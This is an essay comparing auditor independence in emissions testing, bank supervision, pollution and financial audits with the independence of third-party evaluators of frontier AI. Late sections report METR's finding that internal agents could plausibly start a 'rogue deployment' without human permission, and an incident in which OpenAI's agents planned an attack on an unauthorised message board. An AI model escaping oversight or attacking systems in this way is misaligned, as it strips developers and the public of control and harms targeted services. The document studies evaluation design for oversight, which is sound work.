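
New York State licenses private businesses, mostly garages, to test car emissions, and drivers choose where to go. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 sites from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing their cars. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a regular customer's repairs are worth far more to a garage than the test fee.

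Bennett and colleagues describe this as a case of Tirole's three-tier model. The state is the principal and the garage is the overseer. The driver rewards the garage for a false pass by bringing it repair work for years, a side contract that can be tacit.

About 93% of cars passed. After adjusting for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the area, each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points, so roughly one in 80 cars that would otherwise fail passed instead. The first competitor probably has about three times the average effect, and pass rates keep rising up to the fifth or sixth competitor.

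The researchers estimate that, over the four years, garages passed at least 39,000 cars that they would have failed without a rival so close, a number equal to about 2% of all failures. Earlier studies of tailpipe tests in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of failing cars. Even if the true effect of competition is several times the estimate, most of the cheating seems to have other causes.

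The best evidence that garages were cheating, and not just repairing cars better, comes from a rule about sensors. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but the car must then be driven for a while before all its sensors are ready for a test. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could take the test with two sensors unready, and newer cars with only one, so erasing the codes worked better on older cars. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer ones. Some of this gap may exist because newer cars fail less often, which leaves less room for cheating.

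Sites that test only their own fleets, such as those of city governments and power companies, have no customers to lose. Bennett and colleagues' theory therefore predicts that pass rates at these sites won't rise with the number of neighbours, and they didn't. But the coefficients imply that pass rates fell by about 0.8 points per neighbour, which is much larger than the main effect. Competition can't explain this fall, so fleets in crowded areas probably differ from other fleets in ways that the data don't capture.

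Each additional rival nearby raised the pass rate about four times as much at new garages as at established ones. The researchers conclude that newcomers lead a "race to the bottom", but among garages with no rivals, the pass rate was almost one percentage point lower at new garages than at established ones. The paper's estimates imply that a new garage becomes more lenient than an established one only when both have at least five rivals nearby, and the average garage had 1.6.

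Bennett and colleagues accept that they can't prove causation, since garages choose their locations. Still, New York's vehicle testing system is similar to the licensing scheme that Hadfield and Clark propose for AI. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Competition was associated with leniency despite this enforcement, though garages might have been more lenient without the audits.

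### Markets where competition helped

However, ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P entered a market that A.M. Best had covered alone, according to a 2008 paper by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips that Becker and Milbourn cite. A second rater may improve ratings and a third may make them worse, but New York's garages don't fit that pattern, since the first competitor had the largest effect on leniency.

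They also cite Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), who found that competition improved stock analysts' forecasts. Investors who use these forecasts pay for them indirectly, while the companies the analysts cover do not. Stock analysts also make short-term predictions, so their clients soon find out who was wrong. Either difference could explain why competition helped there, and the comparison can't show which one did. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat did isolate the effect of who chooses and pays the overseer.

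Pressure from regulators may also matter. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examines ratings of government debt. DBRS, a newer agency, appears to have rated leniently to establish itself. Stronger regulation of the agencies weakened any tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

### Bank supervisors that banks can't dismiss

State-chartered banks in the United States have both a state and a federal supervisor. Since the Riegle Act of 1994, the two have taken turns examining most of these banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Each examination produces a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure), called CAMELS after the six things it covers, including capital, management and liquidity. The schedule doesn't depend on a bank's health, so neither supervisor should systematically see the same bank in worse condition than the other does.

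*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how the two supervisors rate the same banks. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the data run from 1996 to 2010 and cover banks with less than $10 billion in assets and a rating of 3 or better, though one of the researchers said the results also hold for weaker banks.

Federal supervisors lowered ratings about twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. The gap was largest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. After federal examinations, banks reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits, which suggests that the examiners made them face problems they had been putting off. Banks also tidied up their accounts slightly before federal examinations.

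States whose supervisors were most lenient relative to federal ones had more bank failures. Their banks were less likely to repay the government aid they received in the financial crisis, and the assets of their failed banks sold at larger discounts. This evidence is weaker because nobody assigned banks to states at random. Agarwal and colleagues find that local unemployment explains more of state leniency than any other factor they tested, and a weak local economy can also make banks fail on its own. Their comparison of individual banks is more persuasive. Banks with larger gaps between their state and federal ratings were more likely to get into severe trouble later.

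Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that corruption, including the hope of a later job at a bank, explained state supervisors' leniency. The supervisors seem to have been lenient because they cared about the local economy and had too little money and too few skilled staff. An earlier draft of the paper, from January 2012, also listed capture by the industry as a partial cause.

State supervisors objected strongly to that draft. Their professional association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012), told the researchers in a letter that they had no evidence of capture. It also argued that state and federal supervisors coordinate throughout, so a rating rarely belongs to one agency alone, and that supervisors often changed ratings between examinations during the crisis. It pointed out that 86% of the observations came from banks whose examinations alternate between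 the state and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and that the draft described the FDIC as quicker both to lower and to raise these banks' ratings. That could mean the FDIC is more decisive rather than stricter.

Possible coordination between the two supervisors doesn't weaken the main result much. Consulting each other should make their ratings more alike, so a twofold gap is more striking if they do. *Supervising Failing banks* (2026) later used the same rotation to study the 2008 crisis, and a comparison of the banks' characteristics supports treating the choice of examiner early in the crisis as close to random.

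CSBS's best objection is that a harsher rating isn't necessarily a correct one. An examiner who knows the local economy may be right to wait before downgrading a bank, and many problems get fixed without a downgrade. Later failures give some support to the federal view, but the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* concludes only that the inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective, which the 2013 draft had stated as a fact.

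Banks also have some choice of supervisor, because exchanging a state charter for a national one changes who examines them. JPMorgan Chase moved its main bank from a national to a state charter and back during the study period. Agarwal and colleagues also find that the gap between state and federal strictness is related to which states banks choose to enter. A supervisor with a separate mandate therefore can't be dismissed by any one bank, but it still faces some competition from other supervisors.

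### Two overseers at once

Joint audits go further than rotation by having two accounting firms examine the same company and sign the same accounts. A company that wants a flattering opinion must then get both firms to agree to it. But either firm can still leave the hard work to the other, and the company can still choose two lenient firms.

Bank supervision offers a rough test of whether more overseers are stricter, in a setting where banks don't hire their supervisors. Before the Riegle Act, state-chartered banks faced state and federal oversight at the same time. Afterwards, the two supervisors alternated. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision was significantly more lenient under the alternating arrangement, which fits the view that two overseers are stricter together than in turn. But a bank under the old system also had the tougher federal supervisor in every period, and the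 law was meant to spare banks two examinations in one year. The comparison therefore can't show whether working side by side made either supervisor stricter.

Joint examinations still take place. CSBS explains that the two agencies settle the findings and the rating together, and that each may issue its own report if they can't agree. Separate reports are rare. The examiners may usually reach the same conclusions, or they may negotiate away their differences before anyone writes them down, which would weaken the check that a second agency is meant to provide.

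A second overseer without real power adds little. Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, failed in 2008 while the Office of Thrift Supervision was its main overseer and the FDIC its second. A congressional investigation blamed much of the failure on inconsistent oversight by the two agencies, which delayed action. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors replies that the FDIC had only backup authority, which the FDIC board's own policy severely limited. On either account, having two agencies didn't lead to timely action.

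### What carries over to AI evaluation

How far these results apply to AI depends on who chooses the overseer and how soon anyone can tell that a report was wrong.

| Overseer | Who chooses it | When a wrong report comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Rating agency | Mostly the bond issuer, though S&P and Moody's rate almost everyone | At default, sometimes many years later |
| Car tester | The driver | At a state audit or a later test, if ever |
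| Bank supervisor | The law, once the bank has picked a charter | At the next examination, or when the bank fails |
| AI evaluator under a voluntary agreement | The developer | At another evaluator's test, or after an incident |

Evaluators that a developer selects most resemble the garages. They could well face more pressure to be lenient, because a garage that fails a car risks losing one customer out of hundreds, while an evaluator with three clients may lose a third of its work. In New York, competition also affected results where the test was easiest to manipulate, and much of an AI evaluation is a judgement, which is easier to skew than a sensor reading. On the other hand, a garage exists to make money from repairs. A non-profit evaluator that takes no fees has less to gain from pleasing a developer, although it still needs the developer to give it access.

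The bank results are more relevant to public regulators. They suggest that an overseer the company can't dismiss is sometimes strict, but that a separate mandate doesn't guarantee it. A regulator that has too few experts, or worries about driving a large employer away, could be lenient without any side contract with the company. Adding a second regulator with the same worries wouldn't help much.

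The largest difference is that AI evaluations can be checked against far fewer failures. Becker and Milbourn could test ratings against defaults because their sample had about 18,700 observations, of which 1% ended in default. If six developers each released four frontier models a year, and 1% of those models later caused a serious failure, researchers would need nearly 800 years to collect as many failures. The shortage also weakens reputation as a check on evaluators, since an evaluator can't lose its good name over a mistake that nobody has discovered. Agencies rate some company bonds 10 or 20 years before they mature, and even this delay seems to leave room for leniency.

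The banking study is the better template for research on AI because two overseers' reports on the same subject can be compared even if nothing has failed. CSBS and the researchers agreed that in the ideal experiment, both supervisors would examine the same bank at the same time without consulting each other. CSBS thought this virtually impossible to approximate with banks, whose condition changes between visits. It is fairly easy with AI, because two evaluators can test identical copies of a model. This would show which evaluator is more lenient, but not which one is right unless some of the copies contained a planted flaw.

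## Does it matter who appoints and pays the auditor? Evidence from pollution audits in Gujarat and from financial auditing

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when factories can no longer choose and pay their auditors. Their experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat is probably the most direct evidence on whether it matters who appoints and pays the auditor. They could check pollution audits by having a second team take its own readings at the same chimney a few days later. Bank examinations are harder to check, because when two examiners disagree, nobody can go back and measure how sound the bank was that week.

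### How plants bought their audits

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hired a private audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported the results.

Under the scheme's safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, the regulator could withdraw a certificate for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Yet auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

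Auditors reported suspiciously many readings just under the legal limit. They put 93% of plants within the limit for dust from boiler chimneys, and 73% between 75% and 100% of the limit. When independent teams measured the same chimneys, only 19% of the readings fell in that range and 59% were over the limit. Plants cleaning up just enough to comply would not explain the auditors' readings, because the independent readings would then have clustered just under the limit too.

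Some of this looks like a tacit side contract, and some of it was probably corner-cutting. The independent teams also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors did, and no plant would pay an auditor to make it look dirtier. An auditor who skips the measurement and writes down a number safely within the limit makes dirty plants look cleaner and very clean plants look dirtier.

### What the experiment changed

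The sample was all 473 plants that the researchers found eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
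3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges never audited plants of this class themselves, so they were not competing for the same clients.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

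Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. This gave the researchers an independent measurement for both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of reported over true compliance, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

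False reporting, shown in the last row, fell by about 80%. Advance notice of the audits can explain little of the 29 points. Plants in both groups knew when the auditor would come, so they could have run cleaner that day and dirtier when the colleges visited, but that would also have affected the new system, where the gap almost disappeared.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. The estimate depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish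 from chance.

The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the improvement came from the worst polluters, the only plants with much to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

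### Which part of the package worked

Nobody knows how much each change mattered on its own, because every plant under the new system got all four together. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, and Duflo and colleagues judged the sample too small to test the changes separately. They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the extra money or hand some back to the plant. Checks are weak if plants can still choose their auditor, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Random assignment isn't enough if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring anything.

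Accuracy pay started a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution had been falling at plants under the new system, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as accuracy pay began. This is suggestive, but at about the same time the researchers showed auditors how they would have scored in the first year, and the number of audit firms working under the new rules rose from 18 to 27.

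Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a pollution reading within the legal limit at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. Better auditors therefore don't explain the main result. The comparison also counts against the idea that extra income made auditors more honest, since a firm would have had that income whichever plant it was auditing.

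The accuracy pay was also small compared with what a determined polluter could offer. The gap between the best and worst rates was 17,500 rupees (about $350) per audit. The score averaged many readings, so a single false report would hardly change it. Auditors could also lose future assignments or their certificates. Still, the package probably worked partly because false reports had been cheap to buy. A frontier AI developer might lose many millions from a delayed release, so a package of this strength might not stop it from paying auditors to stay silent.

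According to J-PAL, the regulator extended random assignment across the state in 2015. Software chose each plant's auditor, and the plants paid a fixed price. During the experiment, the auditors were paid from funds raised for the study, so the plants could not threaten to withdraw the money. AI companies could make that threat if assessments depended on a voluntary fund. Duflo and colleagues measured the effect for only two years, and they warn that it could fade if the colleges started colluding with the auditors.

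### Random appointment in Italian towns

A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of who appoints the auditor. Italian towns must have professional auditors review their budgets, and until 2011 mayors could choose the auditors. The government then switched to random assignment, which took effect in each town when its current auditor's three-year term ended, between 2012 and 2015. The working paper *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli 2022) compares towns that switched early with those that had not yet switched.

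After the switch, fewer auditors had local ties. The share living in the town they audited fell from 31% to under 1%, and the share with the same surname as a local politician fell from 7% to 1%. Towns increased their debt repayments by 9% and their budget surpluses by 8%, mostly by collecting more property tax from people who had been avoiding it. The effects were larger where the previous auditor had been eligible for a second term, which suggests that hope of reappointment had made auditors lenient.

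These changes in budgets don't directly show that the auditors' reports became more accurate. Random assignment also almost ended reappointment, so the study can't fully separate the effect of losing the mayor's favour from that of losing the prospect of further work. But no colleges rechecked the auditors' work in these towns, and there was no new bonus for accuracy, so appointment seems to matter even without Gujarat's other reforms. According to a later abstract of the paper, the effects grew with the auditors' expertise, which is a reason not to draw names from too wide a pool. Vannutelli also reports that large towns regained the right to appoint the head of the audit committee in 2019.

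### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Financial auditing is the largest system in which the examined party pays the examiner. Enron, an American energy company, used partnerships it controlled to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. It went bankrupt in December 2001, shortly after cutting its past reported profits by almost $600 million. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services, including consulting. When an Andersen accounting specialist objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained, and Andersen took him off its work for the company.

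A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice after its staff shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but the firm had already collapsed. The case was about destroying evidence and did not establish that Andersen had sold Enron a favourable audit. Capture explains the fees and the removal of the specialist at least as well as an explicit deal does.

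Andersen's collapse shows a weakness in the argument that a verifier with many clients won't risk its licence for one of them. Enron brought in about half a percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm stood to lose far more from leniency than it could gain. But Enron mattered far more to Andersen's Houston office and to the partner in charge of the audit. An AI evaluator with many clients would have the same problem if one team's careers depended on a single developer.

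Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register and inspect audit firms and fine them when necessary. The act also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to a colleague after five years. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, had asked Congress to make companies change audit firms periodically, but it did not. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, through a committee of the board.

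### What inspection and rotation achieved

The PCAOB must inspect audit firms with at least 100 listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspections reached different auditors at different times, and Gipper, Leuz and Maffett used this to estimate the effect of inspection in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*. Share prices reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor came under the new oversight, and trading volume around annual reports rose too. This is good evidence that inspection made investors trust the accounts more, but it can't show directly that the accounts became more accurate, because nobody remeasured the companies' true profits.

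Rotating audit partners had much less effect. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, studied American companies from 2008 to 2014. The sample included 2,385 mandatory rotations at 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms, according to CPA Practice Advisor. Audit quality did not decline the longer a partner stayed, and the study found little sign that a new partner brought a fresh look. Audit fees fell and working hours rose after a rotation, then both changes gradually reversed.

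Partners may not have been captured within five years, or the new partner may have the same reason to please the client as the old one, because the firm still wants to keep the business. The study can't separate these explanations. An earlier version, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), found that changes of audit firm were more disruptive than mandatory partner rotations and more likely to affect quality, though companies often change firms for reasons that affect quality anyway. Gujarat's old system made plants change audit firms after three years and still produced false readings, so rotation seems to do little when the client picks the replacement.

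The PCAOB, which inspects audit firms, also cut its 2026 budget by 9.4%, with 47 fewer staff (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget board member salaries in historic move*). Its chair, Jim Logothetis, wants inspectors to look less at individual audits and more at each firm's internal quality controls because, he says, "audit quality is produced by systems, not by isolated engagements" (CFO Brew, *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*). In June 2026 the board proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate those controls (Corso 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

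Reviewing a firm's procedures may well prevent more honest mistakes per hour of an inspector's time, but it is a weaker defence against collusion, because a firm with excellent procedures can still make an exception for one important client. The CLS Blue Sky Blog essay *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) raises the suspicion, without proving it, that inspectors are under pressure to overlook problems at the largest firms. A PCAOB *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* gives falling deficiency rates as a reason to cut the PCAOB's staff, but the rates could be falling because audits are better or because inspections are milder.

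### Could someone repeat an AI evaluation?

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) draws on this history to recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. It also suggests an oversight board that could discipline auditors, require companies to change auditors periodically, and stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. The evidence is stronger for taking the choice of auditor away from the company than for rotation. In Gujarat, though, independent appointment came with a second measurement that could reveal which auditors had reported falsely.

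That measurement worked because the colleges sampled the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same points and with the same methods, and compared the results with a fixed legal limit. Only some AI evaluations can be repeated this closely and have a fixed limit to compare the results with.

| Part of the evaluation | What a second team can do | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a fixed set of tasks | Run the same tasks on the same version of the model | Repeat readings in Gujarat |
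| Open-ended search for dangerous behaviour | Replay what the first team found, but not prove that a clean search was thorough | Inspection of an audit file |
| Judgement that a model is safe to release | Review the reasoning | Inspection of an audit file |

A model's answers can vary from one run to the next, even when two teams run the same fixed tasks on identical copies of it. Suppose a model breaks into a simulated network in 5% of attempts. An honest evaluator who makes ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no break-in, while a second team that makes 100 attempts will almost certainly see one. Their results can therefore differ even when both teams are honest. Both teams would have to agree in advance on the number of attempts, the tools the model gets and the time it has, and keep complete logs.

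The value of a repeat evaluation depends heavily on how reliably it finds suppressed evidence. In the running example, if a second team repeats 20% of evaluations and always finds any evidence the evaluator hid, the evaluator stays honest without any reward as long as it would lose more than 200 if exposed. If the second team finds hidden evidence only half the time, that loss has to be more than 450.

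Frontier AI also has too few evaluations for Gujarat's system of paying auditors for accuracy. If developers release 24 frontier models a year in total, checking a fifth of the evaluations would mean repeating about five. With four evaluators, each one's accuracy score would rest on one or two comparisons. It would be better to repeat every fixed test that could delay a release, which costs little once the first team has built the test, and to repeat the expensive open-ended searches only in a few evaluations chosen at random.

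Like the engineering colleges, the second team would also need the skill to do the work and no prospect of getting the same clients. An evaluator that hopes to win the developer's next contract has a reason not to expose a rival's leniency, even if it can reproduce every number.

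## How independent the private evaluators of frontier AI are

The private evaluators of frontier AI have different funders and set themselves different rules, so their interests may diverge in ways that make collusion harder. But they all depend on developers for access, and often for permission to publish.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR's funding comes from foundations, pooled charitable funds and individual donors, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and turns down donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. It does accept large amounts of free tokens, the units developers use to measure usage of their models.

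Those tokens may be worth a lot. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's own researchers each use around $600 of tokens a day. If 25 people at METR each used that much on 250 days a year, their tokens would be worth about $3.75 million. Supplying them may cost a developer much less, so this could be one of the favours worth more to the evaluator than to the giver. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR says free computing and its work with non-public models incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies."

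Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people who use and train them. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo says it generally asks whoever commissions an evaluation to pay the market rate, because evaluators should earn a fair income. Irregular, a commercial security-testing firm formerly called Pattern Labs, has tested models for OpenAI.

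| | METR | Apollo Research | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors, plus a small European contract | Whoever commissions the work, generally at market rates | OpenAI offers all its assessors payment, which some decline |
| What it takes in kind | Free tokens, access to unreleased models | Access to unreleased models | Access to unreleased models, possibly free credits |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | No money from AI companies; discloses the conflicts it can't remove | No fee that depends on results; no other grants or investments from clients; staff with a financial interest step aside | OpenAI says no payment depends on results |
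| Who approves publication | OpenAI approved its GPT-5 report; no company could veto its 2026 industry report | OpenAI approved its report on o1; since November 2026 OpenAI can request redactions | OpenAI approved its GPT-5 report |

The entries for Irregular come from the general terms that OpenAI gives its assessors, and Irregular may have stricter rules of its own.

A developer can cut Apollo's income by hiring someone else, but it has no such hold over METR, which is funded by donations. METR still depends on developers for access to their models. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies share their private models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". A developer therefore can't offer METR income in return for a mild report, but it could offer access. Despite this dependence, nothing in the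 funding rules shows a side contract.

Commercial evaluators can also have other ties to the developers they evaluate. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside. According to NPR, Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to use Anthropic's AI tools, and the two companies' press releases didn't mention the possible conflict. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict when it audited Enron while selling it other services. Accenture's other work with Anthropic is a reason to worry about its reports, but it isn't evidence that anyone has softened one.

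Goodfire, which OpenAI chose as an assessor in November 2026, is a less clear case. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests some independence. But OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's assessments and will use them to improve their models. That makes Goodfire closer to a contractor than to an overseer, regardless of what it publishes.

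### Permission to publish

OpenAI disclosed parts of its contracts with evaluators in November 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives these terms:

1. Assessors sign a confidentiality agreement. It covers OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, the assessor's own results and the terms of the contract.
2. Assessors may use their results for non-commercial research, but they need OpenAI's written approval before they publish anything.
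3. OpenAI offers every assessor payment or free use of its models, and never makes it conditional on the results.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract excerpts give it broader power, since they require its approval in addition to confidentiality and don't limit its reasons for refusing. The contract terms are also confidential, so an evaluator might not be free to say that OpenAI had blocked its report. OpenAI names reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular that it approved, but this doesn't show whether it refused any others.

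In one excerpt, the confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and by then most of the public will have moved on to newer models. OpenAI also decides how much of outside evaluators' work to mention in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reports evaluators' findings there "where possible and relevant".

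The terms have changed since then, but not always in the evaluators' favour. METR's review of four developers, the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, needed no company's approval. The terms were tighter when METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring software, as described in The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could also redact sensitive information, which the evaluators then couldn't independently disclose.

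The November 2026 agreements let evaluators say more about what is missing. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work inside OpenAI, starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs, approves its staff and decides on its requests for further access. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months.

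| Work | What the developer can keep from the public | What the evaluator can say about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's general terms, November 2025 | Any publication, by withholding approval | Possibly nothing, as the terms are confidential |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Non-public information about itself | That an important redaction exists |
| Monitoring review, October 2026 | Sensitive information and all detail beyond a summary | Nothing about specific redactions |
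| Transluce pilot, November 2026 | Trade secrets, other non-public information, all results on internal-only models | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |
| Apollo pilot, November 2026 | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions limit the conclusions |

The last column matters because OpenAI gains less from a redaction that the evaluator can mention. Readers who learn that OpenAI removed evidence behind a conclusion can take that into account when judging it. If the evaluator must keep quiet about redactions, readers can't tell whether a reassuring report reflects a harmless model or censorship.

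Transluce is barred from publishing results about internal-only models, which is a more serious restriction. A company uses its most capable models internally before it releases them, and Transluce can't warn the public about a danger that appears at this stage. Transluce will send its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has some power but is part of the organisation under examination.

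Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also lets the company keep an employee's account out of a report by declining to confirm it, although Apollo can then say that OpenAI declined.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Some delay is reasonable, because publishing a security flaw immediately would help attackers. But it also means that the public mostly hears about problems the company says it has solved.

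### The *Frontier Risk Report*

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the most useful case for studying how dependence affects an evaluator, because METR explains how its relationships with companies influenced the work. METR assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it.

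The work went as follows:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company chose which of its non-public information METR could publish. Until it approved some, it could leave the exercise without any public notice.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It asked for no approval, but made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

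The silent exit is the weakest part of this design, because a company could read its private report before deciding whether to stay. Suppose five companies join, each has an independent 20% chance of a damaging finding, and any company with one leaves. There is a 67% chance that at least one company leaves, but no published report would contain a damaging finding. For much the same reason, Bolton and colleagues wanted bond issuers to pay for ratings before seeing them. The option to leave can matter even if no company uses it, because an evaluator that wants all four companies in its report has a reason not to upset any of them.

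Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed these changes only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it didn't mark every removal. Readers therefore can't check METR's judgement of what was important.

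METR says it relies on good working relationships with companies, and that this led it to offer the silent exit and to object to relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, but it stands by its conclusions.

Leaving out a claim one can't defend is ordinary editing, but raising fewer objections to redactions to stay on good terms with a company is leniency, probably caused by METR's need for future access. Still, no company is known to have promised anything in return, and METR published its own reasons for doubt, which it would be unlikely to do if it were hiding a bargain. The report therefore shows dependence on the companies without a side contract.

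The decision not to compare companies may matter more than METR's account implies. A finding that agents at four companies could escape control embarrasses each company less than a finding that its own safeguards are the worst. Avoiding comparisons therefore makes companies more willing to take part, but it also removes much of the pressure on the worst one to improve.

### Access by invitation

A developer that can keep an evaluator from finding much doesn't have to buy its silence. METR's review of the Hugging Face break-in shows how far the terms of access can limit an investigation, even when there is no obvious problem with publishing the results.

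For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR worked at OpenAI's offices. They mostly studied the week from 7 to 13 July, when OpenAI's agents planned the attack on an unauthorised message board. According to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI first gave the team two days, then invited it back twice, for six days in total.

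The three team members had at most 18 working days between them to analyze an incident with an enormous volume of records. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

The review was largely free to publish its findings. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The report also revealed how large the attack was, which was unfavourable to OpenAI. But the team still depended on OpenAI, because it could stay only as long as OpenAI wanted it there.

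Economists' models usually take the chance of finding evidence as given, but here the developer can change it, for example by shortening the evaluator's visit. In the running example, evaluations turn up damaging evidence 10% of the time. If a shorter visit cuts the chance of catching a dangerous model from 50% to 20%, they turn it up only 4% of the time. Paying the evaluator more for reporting bad news doesn't fix this, because the evaluator can't report evidence it didn't have time to find.

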